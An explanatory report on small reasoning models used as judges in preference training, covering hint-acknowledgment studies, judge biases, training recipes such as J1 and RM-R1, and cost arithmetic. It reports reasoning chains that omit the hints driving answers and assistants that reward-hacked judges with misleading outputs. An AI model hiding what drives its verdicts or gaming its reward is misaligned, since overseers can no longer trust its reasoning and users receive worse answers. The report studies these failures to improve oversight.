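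In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether reasoning models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a chain is complete. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chains mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

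Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged a hint about breaking into the answer key 79% of the time, but a hint giving a Stanford professor's opinion only 54% of the time.

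Model size predicted almost none of the variation in Young's results. A 7B model scored 56.9% and a 32B model from the same family scored 81.0%, but another 32B model scored only 56.3%. A small judge's reasons may therefore be as complete as a large one's.

Acknowledgment rates depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. For the professor's opinion, a second classifier, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", found an acknowledgment rate of 97%, compared with 54% for the first classifier. A chain can mention the professor and then present its conclusion as independent work.

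### Judges that reason

The models in those experiments answered questions rather than comparing responses. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models as judges in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They added false claims that most people, or an expert, favoured the wrong option. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same family, but only R1 is a reasoning model. R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to reason from R1's outputs. The table shows how many points of accuracy each judge lost, averaged over four datasets in each column.

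| Judge | Majority claim, human preferences | Expert claim, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no reasoning | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1-70b, reasoning | 27.8 | 19.8 |

The reasoning judge lost less accuracy in three of the four comparisons. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning improved robustness only on factual questions, not on human preferences. The measurements are noisy, since R1-70b's accuracy on the same mathematics questions, before any false claim, was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also found that injected cues swayed judges less when they reasoned. Reasoning seems to reduce the influence of such cues but not remove it, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still fell from 73% to 37% on one of the preference datasets.

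The researchers also read the reasoning of the two reasoning judges. It typically began with an independent assessment, then mentioned the conflict with the majority, and gradually changed the criteria until they favoured the majority's choice. A reader who saw only the last part would take it for an independent judgement. Reasoning also introduced a new weakness, as inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made these judges favour the later one.

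None of these studies measured both how often irrelevant claims change the verdicts of judges that reason before comparing two responses and how often the judges' reasoning mentions those claims. The best available evidence is indirect. Reasoning judges still change their verdicts in response to irrelevant claims, and reasoning models often leave such influences out of their chains of thought.

### Writing down the evidence first

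A developer could instead change what the judge must write before its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three procedures on five ordinary judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- The plain procedure asks for a verdict and a brief explanation.
- Structured chain of thought tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- Proof-Before-Preference first has the judge write notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. The program locks these notes, and the judge then scores both texts using only the notes.

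The researchers asked one language model for two equivalent summaries of each document, so neither should have won consistently. They labelled Summary 1 as the work of a language model and Summary 2 as the work of an older summarizing program. The table shows how often each judge chose Summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons, without the labels and with them. Judges could also declare a tie.

| Judge | Plain | Structured chain of thought | Proof-Before-Preference |
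|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0% → 100% | 9.7% → 68.0% | 3.4% → 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% → 86.0% | 11.0% → 66.0% | 3.7% → 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0% → 100% | 20.6% → 92.0% | 9.3% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% → 75.0% | 16.8% → 86.7% | 5.8% → 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51.0% → 100% | 14.2% → 80.5% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

Structured chain of thought made the labels more influential for every judge. It also made the judges more vulnerable to padding. Adding redundant text to one summary moved 9 to 14% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4 to 11% under the plain procedure and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. The published prompt for structured chain of thought puts the verdict before the explanation, although the researchers describe the judge as writing notes and scores first. The poor result may therefore not apply to a judge that reasons before it answers.

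Proof-Before-Preference resisted the labels mostly by declaring ties, which it did in 82 to 94% of unlabelled comparisons. Ties were the right answer here, since two people who checked 100 pairs found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them. But a preference model learns nothing from a tie about which response is better, and the experiment doesn't show whether the procedure would also miss a small but real difference. In the Mill Street case, having to quote the report should help the judge notice the false ambulance claim.

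The labels may not have worked as Tapwal and colleagues intended. When they reversed the labels, a judge that trusted the source should have switched to Summary 2, but under the plain procedure the judges still chose Summary 1 in 75 to 100% of comparisons. The presence of any label may have pushed them towards the first summary. The researchers describe the labels' influence on this result as negligible in one part of the paper and strong in another.

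They acknowledge other limits too. They tested only summaries, ran each condition once and report no confidence intervals. Their scores for the explanations depend on the program that rated them, and they did not measure the extra cost of the three-stage procedure.

### When a rationale cites the public's principle

A vague principle makes it easier for a judge to rationalize its verdict, because each response will usually fit some reading of the principle. Suppose the prompt for the Mill Street comparison also says that a traffic engineer wrote one of the two responses. If the prompt attributes A to the engineer, the judge chooses A and explains that balance requires accurate claims, which A has. If it attributes B to the engineer, the judge chooses B and explains that balance requires equal space, which B gives.

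Each rationale cites the townspeople's principle and gives a defensible reason, so a reviewer who saw only one would probably approve it. Comparing the two shows that the label determined the interpretation. The preference model never sees the rationales, so it would learn from the verdicts to treat whatever accompanies such labels as more balanced. Few training prompts contain author labels, but length, headings and a confident tone can have the same effect, and the trained assistant can produce those itself.

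The short stories in the February 2026 study fit this pattern, since "better" is vaguer for a story than for a factual answer. The six judges shifted by an average of about 23 points on stories and 18 on answers, but they mentioned the cue in their reasons in only 2% of story cases and 10% of answer cases.

### A check to run on a judge

A reader with access to a judge can test it on about 100 pairs from the intended task.

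1. Run every pair twice without changing anything. Some verdicts may flip by chance, and later flip rates matter only if they exceed this one.
2. Add an irrelevant claim about one response, then move it to the other. Count every flip, since a net change can hide some of them. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of agents used as judges, a confident assertion credited to an expert had the most effect, and a note that named a source but asserted nothing did no more than a placebo.
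3. Swap the order of the two responses. The winner should stay the same.
4. Delete the principle, then reverse it. Deleting it should change some verdicts, and reversing it should change most of the clear ones. The rule-removal audit by Sadhu and colleagues found that one trained judge often failed such a test. A judge may also fail because it handles negative wording badly, so it helps to try two versions of the reversed principle.
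5. Read the reasoning for the pairs that flipped in steps 2 and 3. A labelling prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) suggests three groups: reasoning that names the outside source, reasoning that accepts a supplied answer without saying where it came from, and reasoning with no sign of the influence.

With 100 pairs, a flip rate of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, so the test can detect a large dependence on a cue but not a small one. For Mill Street, step 2 would show whether the traffic engineer's label can change how the judge reads the balance principle.

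### Accuracy and auditing despite incomplete reasons

A developer could reply that the rationale doesn't need to be complete, because training uses only the verdict. Small judges gain accuracy by reasoning even if their chains leave out some influences on the verdict. This is a good reply for mathematics and code, where developers can check the verdicts against known answers.

Accuracy is a weaker guide to a judge's usefulness when its remaining errors all depend on the same cue, because random errors largely cancel out in the preference model but a consistent bias does not. If one judge is right on 80 of 100 comparisons and errs at random, while another is right on 85 but always errs towards the longer response, the less accurate judge could produce the better assistant. With a contested principle, there may be no agreed answers to measure accuracy against, so the developer has to rely more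 on the rationale in the cases where a judge can most easily rationalize its verdict.

A second defence of written reasons is that a reviewer can check them, whereas a direct verdict gives only a probability. If the Mill Street judge writes that B's ambulance claim is true, a reviewer can check that against the council's report and reject the verdict. Some researchers cited by Young argue similarly that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete.

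How useful the reasoning is depends on which text the reviewer can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a reasoning model's answer. In 55.4% of them the thinking tokens mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. For gpt-oss-120b, one of the models tested, a keyword search found the hint in 93% of the thinking and in none of the answers. A developer who runs an open judge can keep the thinking, but some closed models don't return theirs. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that the provider of one such model bills for the hidden reasoning but never returns it, so a reader can't be sure the visible explanation shows what produced the decision.

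Reading a judge's written reasons can expose a bad verdict, but it can't establish that the verdict followed the principle, because the reasons may leave out the cue that decided it. Swapping cues and checking whether the verdict changes tests this directly, and it works equally well on a judge that writes no reasons. A small judge's reasoning therefore helps the developer find factual mistakes, but the developer still needs the swaps to find out what the verdicts depend on.

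## Training small judges to reason, and assistants on their verdicts

Most of the small judges that gained from reasoning had learned to reason on problems such as math and code, with no training in judging. Developers can also train a small model on judging itself. The usual method, which DynaGuard's developers partly followed, has three steps.

1. Turn judging into a task with a checkable answer, by collecting cases for which the right verdict is known.
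2. Have a stronger model write out its reasoning and verdict on these cases, and train the small judge to reproduce the text. Training a small model to imitate a larger one's output is called distillation.
3. Let the small judge write its own reasoning, and use reinforcement learning to make the chains that end in the right verdict more likely.

### Why reasoning models judge badly without practice

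Khalifa and colleagues looked at what happens when a developer skips all three steps. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models had to check solutions to hard mathematics problems one step at a time. The judges had several faults:

- Changing a few words of the instruction could move a judge's F1 score by 3 to 4 points.
- Some judges solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and then answered in the wrong format.
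- Some kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.
- Others got stuck in a loop, trying one way of checking after another.

Many reasoning chains contained no usable verdict. A 14B judge's accurate chains were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000.

Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32B reasoning model, check solutions whose steps people had already marked right or wrong. They kept 1,000 of its reasoning chains, all of which agreed with the human marks, followed the required format and stayed within a length limit. They then trained four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these chains, and all four became better judges. Training the largest took about four hours on one graphics processor. The 1.5B judge's F1 rose by more than 70 points, so it must have started below 30, and much of its gain probably came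 from learning to finish with a verdict at all. The trained 14B judge also beat a conventional classifier built on the same model and trained on 712,000 marked steps, about 90 times as many as the judge was trained on.

A step in a proof is either right or wrong, and people had already marked these steps. Most requests to an assistant have no such answer, so a developer first has to create one.

### Making a right answer

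*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) built pairs of responses in which one was known to be worse. It had a language model alter each of 17,000 real user requests, and used a response to the altered request as the worse answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one that reached a wrong answer. The judge had to pick the better response in each pair, and a program could check its choice without human labels.

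J1 skips imitation and goes straight to reinforcement learning. A right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the judge write several chains for the same pair and compares them with one another:

advantage of a chain = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge writes five chains, the number J1 uses, and three end in the right verdict. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right chain has an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one has −1.22. Training makes the right chains more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five chains reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

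This reward depends only on the verdict. A chain of reasoning that reaches the correct verdict for a bad reason gets the same reward as a sound one, and a guess between two options is right half the time. Training with this reward therefore doesn't directly discourage rationalized verdicts.

The synthetic pairs also teach a judge to notice when a response does not fit the request. Deciding which of two competent responses is more balanced is a different skill, and only the townspeople could label the Mill Street pair.

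### Small trained judges against larger untrained ones

The table shows the accuracy of two Llama judges before and after J1 training. On the last two tests, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes between chatbots | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
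| Answers that are right or wrong | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 54.0% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval (several constraints at once) | 30.2% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 69.3% |

Training raised the 8B judge to the untrained 70B judge's level on RewardBench and above it on RM-Bench. It closed 82% of the gap on FollowBenchEval, 60% on JudgeBench and 41% on each of the first two tests. Training also improved the 70B judge. After both were trained, the gap between them was wider than before on JudgeBench and on right-or-wrong answers, the two tests that depend most on knowing the correct answer.

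Training raised the 8B judge's score on RewardBench's safety pairs from 64.4% to 85.6%, compared with 77.6% for the untrained 70B judge. This gain is much larger than the one the small Qwen3 judges got from switching reasoning on in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, even though J1 was trained on general requests and mathematics problems.

Training on judging also helped more than training on general reasoning. Another 8B judge, built from the same Llama model, was trained on 800,000 reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 had written for other tasks. It scored 73.7% on RewardBench and 30.5% on JudgeBench, well below J1 on both. But Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a judge on the same pairs to give verdicts without reasoning first, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on those pairs.

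J1 also reduced position bias. The untrained 8B judge reversed its verdict on 44% of the right-or-wrong pairs when the responses swapped places. Training on both orders cut this to 37%, and giving the reward only when the judge was right in both orders cut it to 29%. A version that scored one response at a time could not have this bias, and it gave the two responses equal scores on only 9% of pairs. It was right in both orders on 53.8% of pairs, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version.

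### A judge that writes its own principles

A developer can also train a judge to write the criteria as well as the verdict. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a 27B judge that reads a request and its responses, writes principles suited to them, criticises each response against those principles and scores it from 1 to 10.

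The judge's training had two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate critiques written by DeepSeek-V2.5, a model with 236 billion parameters. The team discarded critiques that led to the wrong answer and cases that were too easy to be useful, which left about 186,000 examples. They trained the judge on these and about a million general examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 237,000 more examples, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise.

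DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote some of the critiques from prompts that included the right answer. The team found that the model sometimes took a shortcut to the answer in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that imitates them learns to justify a conclusion it already has, which is one reason the team gives for following imitation with reinforcement learning.

The table compares judges of different sizes on RewardBench. Where a judge made 32 attempts, it wrote a new set of principles for each one, and the program added up the scores.

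| Judge | Attempts | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16B | 1 | Yes | 82.9% |
| 27B | 1 | Yes | 86.0% |
| 27B | 32 | Yes | 88.5% |
| 236B | 1 | No | 85.3% |
| 671B | 1 | No | 88.4% |

On these figures, giving the 27B judge 32 attempts helped as much as making it 25 times larger, and the team concluded that extra computation at judging time could outperform extra size. The comparison favours the small judge, because limited computing resources meant the two largest judges had only 50,000 examples to imitate and no reinforcement learning, which had added 1.5 points to the 27B judge's accuracy. The 27B judge had also learned from the critiques of a much larger model.

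The repeated attempts helped more than they usually do. Eight attempts added 2.7 points to the 27B judge's average over several tests, compared with 0.6 for a similarly trained judge that only compared pairs. Perhaps the different principles made its mistakes less alike, so voting could correct more of them. That source of variety would be smaller in a Constitutional AI pipeline, where the principle is fixed.

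The judge that wrote critiques also did worse than an ordinary preference model on questions with right answers. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built both on the same 27B model, and the judge scored 59.8% on a test of correct answers, compared with 66.7% for the preference model. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the judge did better, scoring 88.0% against 75.7%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised its score on the first test to 91.6%, so it could recognise a correct answer but often couldn't work one out.

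### What imitation and reasoning each add

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what each training step contributes. It trains Qwen2.5 judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt tells the judge to classify each request as either reasoning or chat. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. For chat, it writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight and justifies the weights.

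For the imitation stage, the team gave labelled pairs of responses to strong models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked them to justify the preferred response. About 8,700 of these justifications were enough for this stage. The team then used reinforcement learning on a larger set of labelled pairs.

Averaged over the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB benchmarks, the 14B judge scored 77.8%, level with GPT-4o at 77.7% and 5 points above an untrained Llama 70B. The 32B judge scored 81.2%, ahead of every larger model in the comparison, including a specialised 70B preference model at 78.8%. Training raised the larger judges' scores more than the smaller ones', as Bai and colleagues found with prompted reasoning in 2022.

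The team also added the parts of the recipe one at a time to the 32B judge and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement only | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement, with rubrics and sorting of requests | 90.8% |
| Imitation first, then all of the above | 91.4% |

Imitation added only 0.6 points on this test, but reinforcement without it became unstable towards the end of training. In one example about the symptoms of an illness, the judge without imitation preferred the response with the more comprehensive list, while the full version identified some of the listed symptoms as not typical.

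Chen and colleagues also trained the same 32B model on labels alone, to give verdicts without reasoning. It averaged 77.4% over the three benchmarks, 3.8 points below the judge that reasoned. On RewardBench the difference was only half a point. Reasoning therefore still helps a trained judge, although a developer who tested only on RewardBench would hardly see the benefit.

The rubrics matter for public constitutions. In the illness example, the judge weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. A similar rubric for Mill Street would probably favour Response A, because B contains a false claim about ambulances. But the townspeople would not have chosen those weights. The judge learned to set them by imitating o3 and Claude, so a small judge can pick up a larger model's reading of a principle along with its skill.

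### Reasoning judges in the training of assistants

Benchmarks test a judge on responses that already exist, whereas in training the assistant keeps changing its responses to suit the judge.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) was an early case of training with a reasoning judge. OpenAI taught its models the text of its safety specification, and a judge that could see the same text helped score their answers during reinforcement learning. Later projects used reasoning judges more widely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 study in which such a judge did better than a rule-based checker on general reasoning questions. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), other developers use reasoning judges to score the individual steps of software agents, in one case against a fixed set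 of principles. That paper warns that an agent can learn to exploit a judge that returns only a number for each step.

Liu, Yu and their co-authors, at Meta and Yale, ran the most direct test of whether a small judge that reasons produces a better assistant than one that answers directly. To keep the standard constant, they treated the verdicts of one model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct by definition, both when training the small judges and when evaluating the assistants.

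The reference judge reasoned at high effort about responses to a wide range of requests and scored each from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The small judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One set learned to give the score directly. The other set, which stopped at 8B because of the cost, imitated the reference judge's reasoning as well as its score and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

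reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81

A judge receives a reward of 0.89 if its score is off by three points, 0 if it is off by nine, and −1 if its answer is in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the judges to follow the format, which cut malformed answers from 5–10% to under 1%.

In a smaller version of the experiment, an 8B judge compared two responses instead of scoring one. The table shows its accuracy against the reference judge's choices.

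| 8B judge | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After training | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Training raised agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, by about 10 points and reasoning by about 5, and the two gains were nearly independent. Reasoning halved the errors that remained after training. Since the reference judge scores 100% by construction, reasoning alone closed about a quarter of the untrained 8B judge's gap to it, and training and reasoning together closed about three quarters. The reference judge's verdicts may differ from what people would have chosen.

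### What happened to the assistants

The team then used the judges that score single responses to train three assistants, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used about 117,000 new requests and ran for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the small judge and the reference judge scored the assistants on 1,000 further requests.

All the assistants trained on direct verdicts ended in reward hacking, where scores from the assistant's own judge rise while its quality by a stronger standard falls. Most reached the small judge's maximum score of 9, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and declined later, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the decline, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

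When assistants were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge kept rising to the end of training. With the 1.7B reasoning judge, scores peaked and then fell, but they peaked higher and fell less than with a 1.7B judge that gave direct verdicts.

The team tried to find out which part of the recipe mattered. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two judges give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

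| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Assistants, by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics from the reference judge | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement only | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement only | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement | 0.859 | Kept rising |
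| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement | 0.893 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test did not predict how well it would train an assistant. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still led to reward hacking. The 8B judge trained by reinforcement alone and the 4B judge trained first by imitation had nearly the same agreement, yet their assistants had different results. In RM-R1, imitation had added barely half a point of accuracy, so a developer might well have dropped it. Here, the rise in the scores the reference judge gave the assistants depended on imitation.

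Judges trained to imitate the reference judge's low- or medium-effort reasoning produced weaker assistants than judges trained to imitate its high-effort reasoning. Of the three, the low-effort judge's assistants showed the most reward hacking. Using an untrained Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge improved assistants very little.

### Why the rising scores mislead

When the researchers read the assistants' outputs, they found that the gains came largely from outputs that misled the judges, including the reference judge.

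The experiment could detect reward hacking only by comparing the small judge with a stronger reference judge, which had the same weakness. The reference judge's scores fell for assistants trained on direct verdicts because it could detect the faults they exploited. Its scores rose for assistants trained on reasoned verdicts because they exploited faults it could not detect, but users would have been no better off.

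Imitation may be the reason. A small judge that copies a larger one's reasoning probably copies its blind spots too, so an answer that fools the small judge is likelier to fool the large one. A judge trained only on scores, or only by reinforcement, develops faults of its own, which the large reference judge can catch. If this is right, requiring the small judge to imitate the large one partly means requiring it to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale also suggest a more favourable explanation, that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising only its verdicts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the large judge that supplied the reasoning also evaluated the results.

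The problem appeared with more than one judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama assistant trained by the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with an 8B judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. An 8B assistant is very unlikely to have become as capable as these much stronger systems. The two Qwen-based assistants did not do as well as the Llama one, so the outcome also depends on the model being trained.

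Some of the improvement may still have been real. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the assistants found the effective exploit late. Stopping before that point might help, but a developer would need a standard independent of both judges, such as human readers, to know when to stop. The researchers at Meta and Yale recommend making judges more robust by training them on misleading outputs, updating their prompts and rubrics, and combining several judges.

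By the reference judge's scores, a 4B judge that reasoned trained a better assistant than a 14B judge that did not. But a developer could not have told from those scores that the 4B judge's assistant had gone wrong, whereas a stronger model could at least detect the 14B judge's failure.

### Moving the large model from labelling to training

Most of these small judges owe part of their skill to a larger model's reasoning, as the table shows.

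| Work | Small judge | Model whose reasoning it imitated | Examples imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 8B | None | None |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B to 32B | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8,700 |
| Liu and colleagues, Meta and Yale | 1.7B to 8B | gpt-oss-120b | 164,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek | 27B | DeepSeek-V2.5 (236B) | 186,000 |

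Distillation therefore still requires a large model, but to train the judge rather than to label responses. J1 is the exception, since its judge never imitated a stronger one, but that judge was tested only on benchmarks and not used to train an assistant. In the Meta and Yale experiment, only the assistants whose judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone ended up visibly reward hacking.

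Whether the move saves anything depends on how much the small judge is used afterwards. Each assistant in that experiment trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full run needed at least 1.2 million verdicts, over seven times the number of examples that gpt-oss-120b had labelled. The small judge could then train other assistants without more labels from the large one.

In the Constitutional AI pipeline, by contrast, the judge labels each pair only once, and Bai and colleagues had about 183,000 pairs to label. Having a large model write reasoning for 164,000 examples to train a small judge takes nearly as many calls as having it label every pair. The small judge then saves little, unless a few thousand examples are enough to train it, as they were for RM-R1, or the developer plans to label many more pairs later.

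A change in the constitution can also make the large model necessary again. None of these five projects trained its judge to apply a supplied list of public principles, and three of the judges write their own criteria. If the town voted to add that a false claim never counts as a side, a judge given its principle in the prompt could in theory apply the new wording immediately. But the audit by Sadhu and colleagues found that a trained judge often kept its verdict after the rule had changed. A developer would have to test for this, and if the small judge failed, the large model would have to write new examples under the amended principle.

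## What reasoning costs compared with a larger judge

A small judge saves money only if the text it writes costs less than the larger judge's higher price per token. Laddha and colleagues calculate the bill in much this way:

cost = number of verdicts × (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens)

A judge's input includes the principle and both responses. A direct verdict is only a token or two long, so nearly all of its cost comes from the input. Reasoning shifts most of the cost to the output, because it adds many more tokens and providers charge more for each output token. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The cost per verdict rises from the price of about 1,500 input tokens to that of about 6,500, and the reasoning accounts for about three quarters of it.

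Reasoning also takes time. A network can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In the example, reasoning increases the number of tokens the network processes by two thirds but accounts for nearly all of the wait.

Subramanian ran Qwen3.5-4B on a laptop, where it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict and wrote a median of 3,319 thinking tokens. Kev-4B, the decision model of the same size, took 0.70 seconds to answer six questions about a pair in one pass. GPT-5.6 with reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds over the network. The laptop was running other jobs, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a small judge on modest hardware can be much slower than a large one in a data centre.

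### What more thinking buys

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained three versions of an 8B judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The table shows how much text each version generated and how well its scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b's, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 0.799 |
| Medium | 200 | 0.860 |
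| High | 982 | 0.893 |

The first 157 extra tokens added 0.061 to agreement, and the next 781 added 0.034. The first step therefore added about nine times as much per token. The low-effort judge also had fewer examples to learn from (125,000 against about 165,000), so length may not explain the whole difference.

A 14B judge that gave direct verdicts reached 0.878, so the 8B judge overtook it only at high effort. Whether that is a saving depends on whether the developer counts operations or money. The operations a model performs per token are roughly proportional to its size, so with a 1,500-token input the two judges need about the same number. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the 8B judge costs about twice as much as the 14B one.

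*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* counted operations directly. The table gives each judge's compute with reasoning as a multiple of its compute without it.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.41× | 1.71× | 1.42× | 4.28× |
| 1.7B | 1.33× | 1.62× | 1.34× | 2.89× |
| 4B | 1.47× | 1.87× | 1.50× | 2.45× |

A direct verdict from the 4B judge should take about 2.4 times as many operations as one from the 1.7B judge. Averaged over the four categories, the 1.7B judge with reasoning used 1.8 times as many operations as it did without reasoning. That is about a quarter fewer than the 4B judge needed, and its accuracy was about a point lower (77.9% against 79.1%). On mathematics and code, the 1.7B judge with reasoning was more accurate than the 4B judge but needed more operations. These ratios make reasoning look more efficient than it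 is, because they count an operation spent on writing the same as one spent on reading.

### Pricing the Constitutional AI comparisons

Bai and colleagues had 182,831 comparisons to label. Repeating that work with each pair shown in both orders, to offset position bias, would require 365,662 verdicts. If the judge used as many thinking tokens per verdict as the 8B judge did, the total would be about 16, 73 or 359 million, depending on the setting.

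The table converts these to dollars using an assumed 1,500 input tokens per verdict and the list prices Subramanian reports. Per million input and output tokens, those prices are $0.10 and $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5, $2 and $12 for GPT-5.6, and $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT-5.6 price is an assumption because the version was unknown.

| Judge | Thinking tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 16 million | $63 |
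| Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 73 million | $91 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 359 million | $234 |
| GPT-5.6, direct | None | $1,100 |
| Opus 5.5, direct | None | $2,200 |

The Haiku rows are illustrative, since Haiku would not think for exactly as long as the 8B judge. Subramanian ran Haiku only without reasoning, so its accuracy with reasoning is unknown. At these prices, the small judge costs about a tenth as much as Opus, even at high effort. But that saves only about $2,000, and Lee and colleagues pointed out that the developer pays for the labels only once. A company that can afford to train an assistant would probably pay that for better labels.

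The saving also disappears if the developer samples ten chains for each verdict to estimate the judge's confidence. At high effort, ten calls per verdict would cost about $2,340, more than direct verdicts from Opus. A developer may still prefer a small judge because it can run locally. Laddha and colleagues point out that a local judge keeps the texts on the developer's own network, and that a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

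### The break-even point

The same formula gives the number of thinking tokens at which a small judge that reasons costs as much as a large judge that answers directly. If we ignore the verdict itself, which is about one token for each judge, the two bills are equal when

thinking tokens = input tokens × (price ratio − 1) ÷ output multiple

The price ratio is the large judge's input price divided by the small judge's. The output multiple is the small judge's output price divided by its input price.

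If a large judge costs ten times as much per token as a small one, output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, and the input is 1,500 tokens long, the break-even point is 1,500 × 9 ÷ 4, or about 3,400 thinking tokens. A small judge that thinks for 982 tokens would cost 36% as much as the large judge, but one that thinks for 3,319 tokens, like the 4B judge on the laptop, would cost 98% as much.

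The published prices give quite different break-even points for different pairs of judges.

| Small judge, reasoning | Large judge, direct | Price ratio | Output multiple | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | Illustrative | 10 | 4 | 3,400 tokens |
| Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 | 20 | 5 | 5,700 tokens |
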